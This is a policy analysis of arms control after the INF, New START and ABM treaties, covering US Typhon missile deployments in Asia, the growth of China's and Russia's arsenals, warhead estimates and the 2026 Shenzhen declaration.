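The Philippines was the first to accept them. A Typhon launcher arrived in the north of the country in April 2024 for joint exercises and stayed after they ended. According to *China insta a Filipinas a retirar el sistema de misiles Typhon* (Morales, 2024), China's foreign ministry urged Manila in December 2024 to remove the system "as it had publicly promised". President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. replied the next month by offering to send the missiles back if China gave up its claims to Philippine waters and stopped harassing Filipino fishermen and boats. China did not take up the offer, and the system was still there in September 2026, according to *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher* (DeCamp, 2026).

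Cooperation with Manila has since grown. In February 2026 the United States announced plans to send more missile systems to the Philippines (Gomez, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm*, 2026). On 5 May the Army fired a Tomahawk from Typhon there for the first time. *US Typhon missile system fired in PH for first time* (Antalan, 2026) puts the target about 630 km away, and the times in *US Army fires Typhon for the first time in the Philippines* (Mandal) imply a 48-minute flight. At that speed a Tomahawk needs about two hours to cover its full range, so it is better suited to hitting airfields and ports than missile trucks, which can drive away in that time. In November the two governments announced that they would upgrade an airport about 120 miles from Taiwan for easier American use (DeCamp, *Philippines To Upgrade Airport Near Taiwan To Expand US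 Military Access*, 2026).

Some critics think the Philippines is taking on too much danger. Chávez argued in *The Philippine Missile Crisis* (2025) that Filipinos could suffer most from the escalation. A launcher within range of China is an obvious target in a war, and the host country may have no say in when that war starts.

Japan moved more slowly. In September 2025 the United States brought Typhon to Iwakuni, an American Marine base, for an exercise. In June 2026 it sent the system to Kanoya, on the southern island of Kyushu. This was the first time Typhon had gone to a base of Japan's own forces, according to The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026). The system stayed through a second exercise that ended on 24 September. Neither government said how many launchers there were.

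The launchers then went to Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa, instead of leaving Japan. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that they would be stored there, not permanently deployed, and that no unit would be stationed there to operate them. He also said that keeping them at Kadena would show how rapidly American forces could deploy, according to Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base*. The arrangement has no announced end date. For that reason, Kadena's mayor, Hiroshi Toyama, feared that it would become permanent, and he demanded that the government withdraw the plan, according to Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026). The Japanese Communist Party's daily, Akahata, asked in *トマホーク発射装置が沖縄に* (2026) whether the defence ministry had kept quiet about Okinawa until after the election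 for governor there. The launchers had arrived by 23 October, according to a Kyodo report relayed by Sputnik's *美军“堤丰”系统运抵日本冲绳嘉手纳基地* (2026).

Australia has accepted the missiles for exercises. The US Army live-fired Typhon there on 16 July 2025, the first time it had done so outside the continental United States, according to Army Times' *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*. It also brought Dark Eagle to the exercise, but that missile is based in Washington State. Even from Guam, Dark Eagle might not reach China, because its published range is slightly shorter than the distance.

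By late 2026 the United States had Typhon launchers in two Asian countries, and both hosts called the arrangement temporary. If each country had a full battery, the launchers could fire a total of 32 missiles before reloading, about a third of the number of Tomahawks that one destroyer can carry.

### China's missiles

China's stock of ballistic missiles with less than intercontinental range about doubled between the 2018 and 2024 editions of the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The 2018 edition put the number at roughly 1,200 to 1,500. The 2024 edition counted 3,100 ballistic missiles in all, 400 of them intercontinental, according to Army Recognition's *China emerges as a global leader in ballistic missile power*, which leaves 2,700. Admiral Harris's figures from 2017 imply a higher starting point of about 1,900 missiles in the banned class, including cruise missiles. Even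 from that starting point, the increase is more than 40%.

Missiles with ranges above 1,000 km account for all of the growth. The 2018 edition listed at most 330 of them, and the 2024 edition about 1,800. The stock of shorter-range missiles, which are useful mainly against Taiwan, fell slightly. *CMPR 2024 thoughts* (2024), from the blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, notes that the Pentagon seems to count the DF-16 in both classes, which makes the division between them imprecise. But one missile type could not account for a change of this size. China can now hit many more of the bases from which the United States would fight.

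According to Erickson (2025), the Pentagon's December 2025 report assessed that China had fielded a conventionally armed version of the DF-27, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. The INF Treaty covered ranges only up to 5,500 km, so it might not have covered this missile even if China had joined.

Little of this growth can be attributed to the American withdrawal. China showed the DF-26, its main missile for reaching Guam, at a parade in 2015. The Pentagon counted at most 30 launchers for missiles of that class in its 2018 report and 200 in its 2020 report. China must have been building them well before the treaty lapsed, and the total rose only to 250 in the four years after the 2020 report. China's stock of medium-range missiles kept growing after 2020, and it may have ordered some of those missiles in response to American plans. But it had other reasons to order them, above all Taiwan,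 so no one can say how many were a response.

### Russia's missiles

When the treaty ended, President Putin promised that Russia would not deploy INF-range missiles in any region before the United States did. NATO dismissed this moratorium because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced a plan to begin periodic deployments of Tomahawks, SM-6s and hypersonic missiles in Germany in 2026. Putin answered that Russia would drop the moratorium if the deployments went ahead.

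On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called it an intermediate-range missile, a type the treaty would have banned. In August 2025 Russia formally ended the moratorium. The Insider reported that Russia's foreign ministry cited the arrival of Typhon in Asia as one of its reasons. In December 2025 Russia announced that Oreshnik missiles had gone on duty in Belarus, which borders NATO territory.

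The treaty's end made all of this easier, since Russia no longer had to hide anything. But the Pentagon said that the Oreshnik was based on the RS-26, which Russia had been testing since the early 2010s. Russia was already cheating, and might have built the Oreshnik anyway and called it an intercontinental missile, as it had done with the RS-26. It probably could not have stationed the missile openly in Belarus under the treaty.

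China was a reason for the United States to leave the INF Treaty, but American missiles meant for China have also caused a dispute with Russia. The Typhon missile system in southern Japan can reach parts of the Russian Far East, and Moscow sent Tokyo a formal protest on 3 September 2026. *Остров невывезения* (Sevriuk and Fenin, 2026) reports that Moscow was also planning military countermeasures.

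### How the predictions of 2019 turned out

Critics of withdrawal had predicted that no Asian ally would host the missiles, and none did for almost five years, until that prediction proved wrong. Vaddi expected Australia to be the most likely host and the Philippines to be reluctant, which was right about the politics of 2019, when Rodrigo Duterte was the Philippine president. Marcos replaced him in 2022, and Chinese ships kept ramming Philippine boats and firing water cannon at them. Also in 2022, Japan decided to acquire missiles that could strike an enemy's territory. The allies changed their minds mainly because of China's actions, but withdrawal mattered because it meant the United States had missiles to send when they did.

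The critics were more accurate about how difficult it would be to base the missiles. Neither host has agreed to a permanent deployment, and local opposition in Japan has been about as strong as they expected. Their other main prediction, that China would respond by building missiles faster, is impossible to confirm, because China has built many more missiles since the US withdrawal but was already expanding its arsenal before it.

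Supporters had argued that cheap mobile missiles would strengthen deterrence. Typhon, which uses missiles that already existed, fits that description fairly well, but Dark Eagle does not. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that missiles of Dark Eagle's type would cost about $41 million each, nearly four times Vaddi's estimate for a Pershing II.

It is harder to judge whether the missiles deter China. China's foreign ministry calls Typhon a strategic offensive weapon, and Beijing has protested against every deployment. This suggests that Chinese leaders do not want the launchers there, but they might protest just as much about a system that made little difference to their plans. The absence of a war over Taiwan does not show that the missiles deter China, because there was no war before 2024 either. The number of missiles can be checked, and 32 would do limited damage to a country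 with thousands of its own and hundreds of airfields, ports and launch sites to hit.

Missile supply now limits the United States more than the treaty did. Typhon and the Navy draw on the same supply of Tomahawks, so a new launcher on land adds a place to fire from but no missiles. Tucker (2026) reports in *US doesn't have enough interceptors for war with China* that the war with Iran and years of neglect have run down American stocks of important missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concludes that the American arsenal can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If that is right, seven years outside the treaty have not removed the disadvantage that was supposed to justify leaving it.

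Some of the most useful new missiles facing China didn't depend on the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Japan was never a party to the treaty and could have built land-based missiles of any range at any time. In March 2026 it deployed its own Type-25 missile on Kyushu. The missile has a range of about 1,000 km, enough to reach parts of mainland China, according to The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missile launcher during major drill with US* (2026). Its crews live on Kyushu permanently, and Japan doesn't have to negotiate with a foreign government over how long they stay. As an ally outside the treaty, Japan could therefore have provided part of the remedy even if the United States had stayed in.

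Leaving the treaty gave the United States a real option to base missiles in Asia, and that option may grow if production recovers and the host countries remain willing. But withdrawal did not reduce China's arsenal, and by the time the first US launcher reached Luzon, China had about twice as many missiles as in 2018. A party that leaves a treaty because of a non-party still has to outbuild that non-party, or at least build enough to matter. The United States had neither the missiles nor the bases ready when it left, while Russia was free to deploy at once.

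## New START and China's refusal to join three-way nuclear limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year. The United States did not accept, and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave China as the reason. When the United States left the INF Treaty, its official reason had been Russian cheating.

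### From signature to suspension

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty covered strategic weapons, meaning heavy bombers and long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Each missile counted as the number of warheads on it, while each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Warheads in storage and shorter-range nuclear weapons did not count. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

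The treaty nearly expired in February 2021 because the first Trump administration wanted a replacement that included China. Joe Biden took office sixteen days before the deadline and agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend it by the full five years allowed.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He objected to admitting American inspectors while the United States was helping Ukraine attack Russian bases, and he said that any future talks would have to take account of British and French weapons. Russia stopped supplying data but promised to stay within the limits. Its last declaration, from September 2022, reported 1,549 warheads, one below the ceiling, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. For New START's last three years, each government had only the other's promise to keep to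 the limits and had to check it with its own intelligence.

### Why Washington did not keep the limits for another year

Putin made his offer on 22 September 2025, and Trump at first said it sounded like a good idea. In January 2026 Trump told The New York Times that he would like China in a new treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". But on 4 February Rubio said that true arms control had become impossible without China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile". *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) compares this remark to Trump's failed attempt of 2020.

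Other American complaints concerned Russia. Trump called New START badly negotiated and accused Russia of violating it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said on 6 February that a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and the growth of China's arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia has about 1,800 shorter-range warheads that New START never limited, and has tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war in Ukraine and American worry about China as the main obstacles to preserving the treaty.

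These are good reasons to want a better treaty, but they do not explain why the United States could not wait a year. The best case for refusing is that the limits kept the United States from uploading, the fastest way to enlarge a deployed force. Uploading means taking warheads out of storage and putting them on missiles that have room for more. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, saw uploading as a reason to keep the limits. Two days before the treaty expired, she warned the Senate that the United States would be worse off if it had to deal with China's build-up while Russia was also uploading quickly.

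The United States has more strategic warheads in storage to upload than Russia, about 1,830 compared with about 810, based on estimates in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). But Gottemoeller's concern was how fast Russia could upload its warheads.

In the weeks after the limits lapsed, neither the United States nor Russia announced that it was exceeding them. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did. DiNanno said American forces would grow only if the president ordered it. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, denied knowing of any informal deal.

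### How many warheads each country has

The table gives estimates for January 2026 that Kristensen and Korda compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A country's stockpile is every warhead its forces could use, including those in storage. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The table leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, of which the United States has about 1,340 and Russia about 1,020.

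| Country | Deployed | Stored | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| China | about 34 | 586 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 |
| Britain | 120 | 105 | 225 |

The American and Russian deployed figures exceed 1,550 mainly because SIPRI counts differently from the treaty. SIPRI includes about 300 American and 200 Russian weapons at bomber bases, and at least 100 American bombs in Europe. Russia's missiles alone carry an estimated 1,596 warheads, slightly more than the old limit, but estimates made without inspections are not precise enough to show a breach.

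China's nuclear stockpile has roughly tripled if measured from the "low-200s" figure in the Pentagon's 2020 report, or slightly more than doubled if measured from independent researchers' estimate of about 290 for 2019. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has also built about 350 missile silos, including 320 in three desert fields where work began in March 2020.

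China's nuclear buildup has slowed recently. SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose by only 20 warheads during 2025, and the Pentagon's latest report also describes slower production. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require it to add 76 to 95 a year. The Pentagon no longer repeats its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, although Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, has continued to cite that figure before Congress.

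American forecasts of China's arsenal have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice what the Pentagon found that year. Even the present total is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce it only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and commercial satellite images have not shown missiles being loaded there on a large scale. The silos' existence is not in doubt, and they worry American planners more than the warhead count does.

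### One limit and two rivals

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. Suppose that number is exactly enough to deter Russia, so any warheads meant for China must be added to it. The number the United States needs then depends on what its planners think the extra warheads are for. The table assumes two warheads for each silo, because a silo is hard to destroy and one warhead might fail.

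| What the planner adds for China | Extra warheads | Total needed |
|---|---|---|
| As many as China now deploys | 34 | 1,584 |
| Two for each of the 100 silos the Pentagon believes are loaded | 200 | 1,750 |
| Two for each of the 350 new silos | 700 | 2,250 |
| As many as a Chinese stockpile of 1,000, all deployed | 1,000 | 2,550 |

The limit of 1,550 warheads is too low in every row, though only trivially so in the first. Much of the shortfall in the other rows comes solely from uncertainty about which silos hold missiles, which can raise the number of warheads a planner needs by up to 500.

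The worst case for the United States is a war with both rivals, or a war with one that leaves it too weak to deter the other. In a 2023 report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *An urgent warning*, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that American forces must be able to deter Russia and China simultaneously. Greg Weaver argued in a paper for the Atlantic Council that this might take more than 1,550 deployed warheads. *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (Amato, 2026) recommends roughly 2,400, close to the table's figure for covering every new silo.

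The United States could reach 2,400 by taking about 730 strategic warheads out of storage. Loading them would take time, but the United States already has most of the missiles. Unlike the INF Treaty, New START limited the deployment of weapons the country already had.

### The case against matching both rivals

Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) argue in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* that a second rival does not make a larger arsenal necessary. In their view, the United States deters an attacker through the damage it could still do after being hit, and this does not depend on its rivals' combined warhead count.

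The United States has about 970 warheads deployed on roughly 12 operational submarines, according to SIPRI. If a surprise attack destroyed every American land-based missile, every bomber and half the submarines, about 485 warheads would survive. The United States could fire 300 at Russia and still have about 185 for China. Doubling China's arsenal would hardly change this result, because more missiles would not help China find submarines at sea.

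The disagreement is mostly about targets. The United States needs more warheads whenever China builds more silos if it wants to destroy Chinese missiles before launch, but not if it only wants to be certain it can retaliate. Targeting the silos also invites an arms race on terms that are bad for the United States. Under the table's assumption of two warheads per silo, China can make the United States deploy two more warheads by digging one more silo, even if it leaves the silo empty. *Optimal Deterrence* (Acton 2025) argues that the United States can keep the benefits of its arsenal while lowering the risk of such a race.

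Supporters of a larger force can reply that a threat of massive retaliation may not be believable if Russia or China uses one or two nuclear weapons in a regional war. Weaver's paper treats such limited attacks as a separate problem from all-out war. But the usual remedy is more shorter-range weapons, which New START did not restrict. The United States was already developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy while the treaty was in force. Although the danger of limited attacks is a reason to build such weapons, it is a weak reason to drop a cap on long-range ones.

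Some people who accept that China's silos change American nuclear requirements still want limits. A 2026 Atlantic Council brief recommends pursuing arms control now, because a build-up would give the United States no bargaining leverage in the near term.

### How far China explains the end of New START

China's expansion came early enough to be a cause, since construction of the silo fields began almost six years before the treaty expired. But the first Trump administration was already insisting on Chinese participation in 2020, when the Pentagon thought China had little more than 200 warheads. Billingslea says he warned Congress in a classified session that year of a massive increase to come, so the administration may have been acting on a forecast that proved largely right. It may also, or instead, have disliked the treaty anyway and used China as a convenient argument.

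The evidence that the limit hurt the United States is stronger than it was for the INF Treaty, though it has shifted over time. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined. A year later Pranay Vaddi, who had criticized the INF withdrawal before joining the White House staff, said that the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. This was a warning about the future, but it carries more weight coming from an administration that supported arms control than it would from a longtime opponent of the treaty.

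Russia offered to respect the treaty's numerical limits and the United States declined, which is some direct evidence that the United States would not have stayed even if Russia had complied. The offer fell short of full compliance because it did not restore inspections, but a government that cared only about Russia would have had little to lose by accepting for a year. China was probably the main reason for the refusal. It mattered less in the failure to negotiate a successor treaty, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its 2023 suspension had made very difficult before Trump returned to office.

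### What China has refused and what it has accepted

In May 2019 China's foreign ministry said that China would not join three-way nuclear disarmament talks. In June 2020 the United States invited it to talks with Russia in Vienna anyway, and the American delegation put Chinese flags beside the empty seats for a photograph. The next month Fu Cong, the ministry's head of arms control, said that China would join the day after the United States agreed to reduce its nuclear arsenal to the size of China's, but that he knew this would not happen.

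China has been more willing to talk about nuclear risks, especially with the United States alone. Officials from the two countries met in Washington in November 2023. In July 2024 China ended those talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Two months later it notified the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific.

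Contacts resumed in 2026, in Geneva and on the margins of other international meetings. They began badly when DiNanno accused China in February of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020. China called the accusation groundless. The organisation that monitors the test ban had detected two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test but could not determine their cause. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that American officials later said the quiet talks covered both this accusation and the growth of China's arsenal.

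*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Senior Chinese officials denied that China had proposed the visits. China also sent officials to New York that month for the "P5 process", an occasional dialogue among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France that dates from 2010.

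Trump raised what he calls denuclearisation with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and reported "a very positive response", but the Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. China has consistently refused to negotiate limits on its own forces alongside the United States and Russia, though it has not refused all talks.

### Testing China's reasons

China's main argument is that its arsenal is much smaller. The American stockpile was about 17 times the size of China's in 2020, using the Pentagon's estimate, and is now six times the size. If China reaches 1,000 warheads, the ratio will fall below four. The argument is getting weaker, though it will remain valid for some time. Even with 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection since abandoned, China would have less than half as many as the United States has now.

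China's arsenal looks much closer in size to those of the United States and Russia if a treaty counts launchers instead of deployed warheads. China has about 2% as many deployed warheads as the United States. But it has about 550 strategic launchers of all kinds, according to Kimball, while the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either of them, although many may be empty.

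The disparity in arsenals is a good reason to reject equal cuts but a weaker one to reject every limit, because treaties can set unequal ceilings, as the 1972 agreement on submarine missiles did. Kimball proposes that all five countries freeze their launchers at present numbers. This would let China keep the silos it has just built, but China would have to accept permanently having fewer launchers than the United States and Russia.

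China also demands that the countries with the largest arsenals cut first. The United States and Russia still have about 83% of the world's usable warheads. The condition Fu set in 2020 would have required the United States to give up more than nine-tenths of its stockpile. On the day of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump described a smaller demand, telling Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building but ask whether he will cut 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, the cut would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China has. This would be a hard bargain for Washington but a possible one, unlike Fu's condition.

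China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and says that it keeps only the minimum it needs to retaliate. It also says that it will never join a nuclear arms race, according to The Wire China. China stores most of its warheads away from their missiles, which is some evidence for the no-first-use promise. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that China has never defined the minimum, and it has doubled its arsenal despite the promise. No-first-use explains why China might be content with fewer weapons than the United States, but not why it cannot accept a limit at whatever number it considers sufficient.

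American missile defences offer a better explanation. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. If they never missed but two had to be fired at each warhead, they could stop 22 warheads. If an American first strike had already destroyed 90% of China's warheads, an arsenal of 200 would leave China with 20, and none would get through. An arsenal of 620 would leave it with 62, and 40 would reach the United States. These assumptions are generous to the United States, but the calculation shows why a small nuclear power might want to become a medium-sized one.

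Washington has been free to build such defences without limit since 2002, when it left the treaty restricting them. In January 2025 Trump announced a much larger system, Golden Dome, which China and Russia jointly criticised that May as destabilising. In the example, 200 interceptors could stop all 62 surviving warheads. China cannot know how many warheads it will need until it knows how large Golden Dome will be, so it has a real reason to refuse a fixed ceiling while American defences are unlimited. This objection would be much weaker if the United States offered to limit interceptors too.

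Secrecy matters more to a country with fewer missiles. Through New START's inspections and data exchanges, the United States and Russia learned where each other's missiles were based, which was tolerable when both had far more than the other could destroy. China has a smaller force and keeps many of its missiles on trucks and in mountain tunnels, so the same information could help the United States plan a disarming strike. This reason for refusing also weakens as China's force grows. Private researchers found the silo fields in commercial satellite images, so at those sites China can still hide only which silos are loaded. Hiding that has a drawback for China, because it encourages American planners to treat all 350 silos as full and to ask for hundreds more warheads. Telling the United States in advance about missile tests, as China did in 2024, gives away very little by comparison.

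Some possible motives do not appear in official statements. Semafor summarises an article in which Tong Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that China's perceived weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. If Zhao is right, China is expanding its arsenal to change how Washington treats it in general, and would have no interest in a ceiling until the arsenal was large enough to do that. Zhao also writes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, so any account of Beijing's motives involves some guesswork.

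### Russia's demand that Britain and France count

When the United States invited China to join the talks in 2020, Russia insisted that Britain and France join as well. Moscow had made a similar demand in the INF talks of the 1980s, but its argument is stronger now. Britain and France have 515 warheads between them, not far short of China's 620. Russian planners can count these two American allies by the same logic that lets American planners count China as a second rival. Britain had already raised its ceiling to 260 warheads when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal.

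Adding Britain and France would make a bargain harder to design. The United States, Britain and France together have about 4,215 stockpiled warheads, against 5,020 for Russia and China, but they have more deployed warheads, 2,170 to 1,830. Each group could choose the measure that makes it look weaker. Treating the countries as two blocs would also require Russia and China to plan as allies, which neither has promised to do in a nuclear war. Russia may have made the demand partly because it expected Britain and France to refuse, but their warheads still count toward the Western total.

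### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of its kind. The last of the four points in their joint declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

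The declaration sets no timetable for this dialogue and does not commit any of the three governments to limit or reduce its arsenal, or to negotiate about doing so. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three governments would stay in touch at working level.

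Much of this dated from January 2022, when the same three countries, with Britain and France, made the statement about nuclear war and said they wanted to make progress on disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the new promise useful but "woefully insufficient", noting that the P5 process has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010. In early December there were still no negotiations on nuclear limits in any format.

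China shifted its position slightly by agreeing to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, after years of rejecting three-way talks on nuclear limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's own statement also left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But one omission, on a day when Xi was hosting both presidents, is weak evidence of a new policy.

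US arms sales to Taiwan may show how firm the promise is. In May Trump was holding back a $12–14 billion arms package for the island, which he called a "very good negotiating chip". *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* (Zhu, 3 December 2026) says domestic pressure may lead Trump to approve new sales. China ended the last nuclear dialogue over such sales, and nothing in the declaration prevents it from doing so again.

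## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the missile programmes of smaller states

American officials could blame China for the end of the INF Treaty and New START because China was building large numbers of the weapons those treaties limited. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty ended in 2002 over the missile programmes of much weaker states, chiefly North Korea, Iran and Iraq. None had tested an intercontinental missile when President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001.

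### The 1972 bargain

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with the agreement that froze the number of their missile launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that if one country could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more to be sure that enough got through, and the first would then want more defences. By giving up the defence of their territory, both governments could stop adding missiles without fearing that they would lose the ability to retaliate.

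The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) let each country keep 100 interceptors around its capital and another 100 at one field of intercontinental missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. The treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory or laying the groundwork for doing so. It also banned testing interceptors based on ships, aircraft, satellites or mobile launchers, and transferring missile defences to other states.

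Critics deny that the bargain restrained the Soviet Union. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours missile defence, quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed Moscow considerably more offensive weapons than it would otherwise have had. On this view, the treaty spared the Soviet Union an expensive contest in missile defence, where the Americans were ahead, and Moscow spent the savings on missiles. The Soviet arsenal did grow a great deal after 1972. But much of the growth came from putting several warheads on each missile, which the 1972 agreements did not limit, and Soviet planners might have wanted more warheads still if they had faced American defences.

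### How smaller states entered the argument

When Ronald Reagan called for a national missile defence in 1983, he was worried about Soviet missiles. Iraq's Scud attacks on Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to smaller states, but the treaty did not limit defences against such short-range missiles. The treaty would restrict American defences against these states only if their missiles could reach American territory. According to PBS, a mid-1990s review led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, supported the intelligence agencies' view that no developing country was likely to threaten American territory with a home-built, tested missile before 2010.

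The Republican majority in Congress then set up another commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. Republican leaders nominated six of its nine members, as the physicist Richard Garwin, one of the Democrats' three choices, recalled in *What we did* (1998). Even so, the members concluded unanimously in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran could "inflict major destruction" on the United States about five years after deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq after ten. Their report, *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, adds that Washington might not know of the decision for several of those years. It also argues that these countries did not need accurate or reliable missiles, because even a few crude ones would serve their purposes.

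On 31 August 1998 North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. It failed to put a small satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American intelligence and made the commission's warning look prescient. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, argues in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that the report and the launch created political momentum that eventually ended the treaty.

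Thielmann also writes that the intelligence agencies had previously dated a missile threat from when a country's forces could use the weapon, but their 1999 estimate dated it from the first flight test. That estimate gave more prominence to what a country could do than to what it was likely to do. Both changes made the threat appear closer, even if the missiles themselves had not changed.

### Attempts to adapt the treaty

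The Clinton administration wanted to keep the treaty. Its first concern was defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty permitted but did not clearly define. Agreements signed with Russia in September 1997 allowed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 km per second, as long as neither country tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 km per second or had ranges above 3,500 km. Faster interceptors were subject to the same testing limits and could not be based in space, and each government would judge for itself whether they complied with the treaty.

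An accompanying memorandum named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. The Senate insisted on a vote, and Clinton never submitted the memorandum, partly because he feared senators would reject it to kill the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*. None of the 1997 agreements took effect. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* also objected that the other 11 former Soviet republics, as non-parties, would be free to build missile defences while the United States would not. But none of the 11 was at all likely to build any.

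The 1997 agreements would not have permitted a defence of American territory. To allow one, the administration gave Russia a draft amendment in January 2000, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*. The amendment would have let each country defend its whole territory from one site with up to 100 interceptors. The United States planned to put its site in Alaska. The table compares the draft with the earlier limits, and with what the United States planned and eventually built.

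| Stage | Interceptors | Sites | Area defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 treaty | 200 | 2 | The capital and one missile field |
| 1974 protocol | 100 | 1 | The capital or one missile field |
| Draft amendment, 2000 | 100 | 1 | Whole country |
| Clinton's full plan | 250 | 2 | Whole country |
| United States, 2026 | 44 | 2 | Whole country |

The United States now has fewer than half as many of these interceptors as the draft would have allowed. An amended treaty could have allowed today's interceptors in Alaska and California if the two governments had made one more change, to permit a second site. Other parts of the American system, including radars in Japan and Turkey, would have required further changes to the treaty. Even an amended treaty would not have allowed Trump's planned Golden Dome.

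*Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy* (Boese, 2000) reports that American negotiators told the Russians that 100 interceptors could at best destroy 20 to 25 warheads accompanied by simple decoys. Russia was then proposing that each country keep 1,500 to 2,000 warheads, so the defence would have stopped less than 2% of them. Moscow worried that the system would grow, and it had good reason to. The American draft would have allowed either government to reopen negotiations from March 2001, and the Americans had already told the Russians that they expected to need more interceptors.

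Putin did not think the smaller states posed a threat yet. His defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, said that countries without strong economies were unlikely to build intercontinental missiles soon, and that fear of retaliation would deter them if they did. Russia proposed a global agreement against the spread of missiles, as well as joint defences against shorter-range ones. Washington was interested in the joint defences but did not accept them as a substitute for protecting its own territory.

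The draft had little support at home either. In April 2000, 25 Republican senators wrote to Clinton that a single site could not protect the country and that the Senate was unlikely to approve such a deal. They were nine short of the 34 needed to block a treaty, but they included the majority leader and the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Jesse Helms. Helms declared any amended treaty "dead-on-arrival". Some of the treaty's defenders also disliked the draft. Keeny complained in *NMD Double-Talk* (2000) that it would "legalize precisely what the treaty was designed to prohibit".

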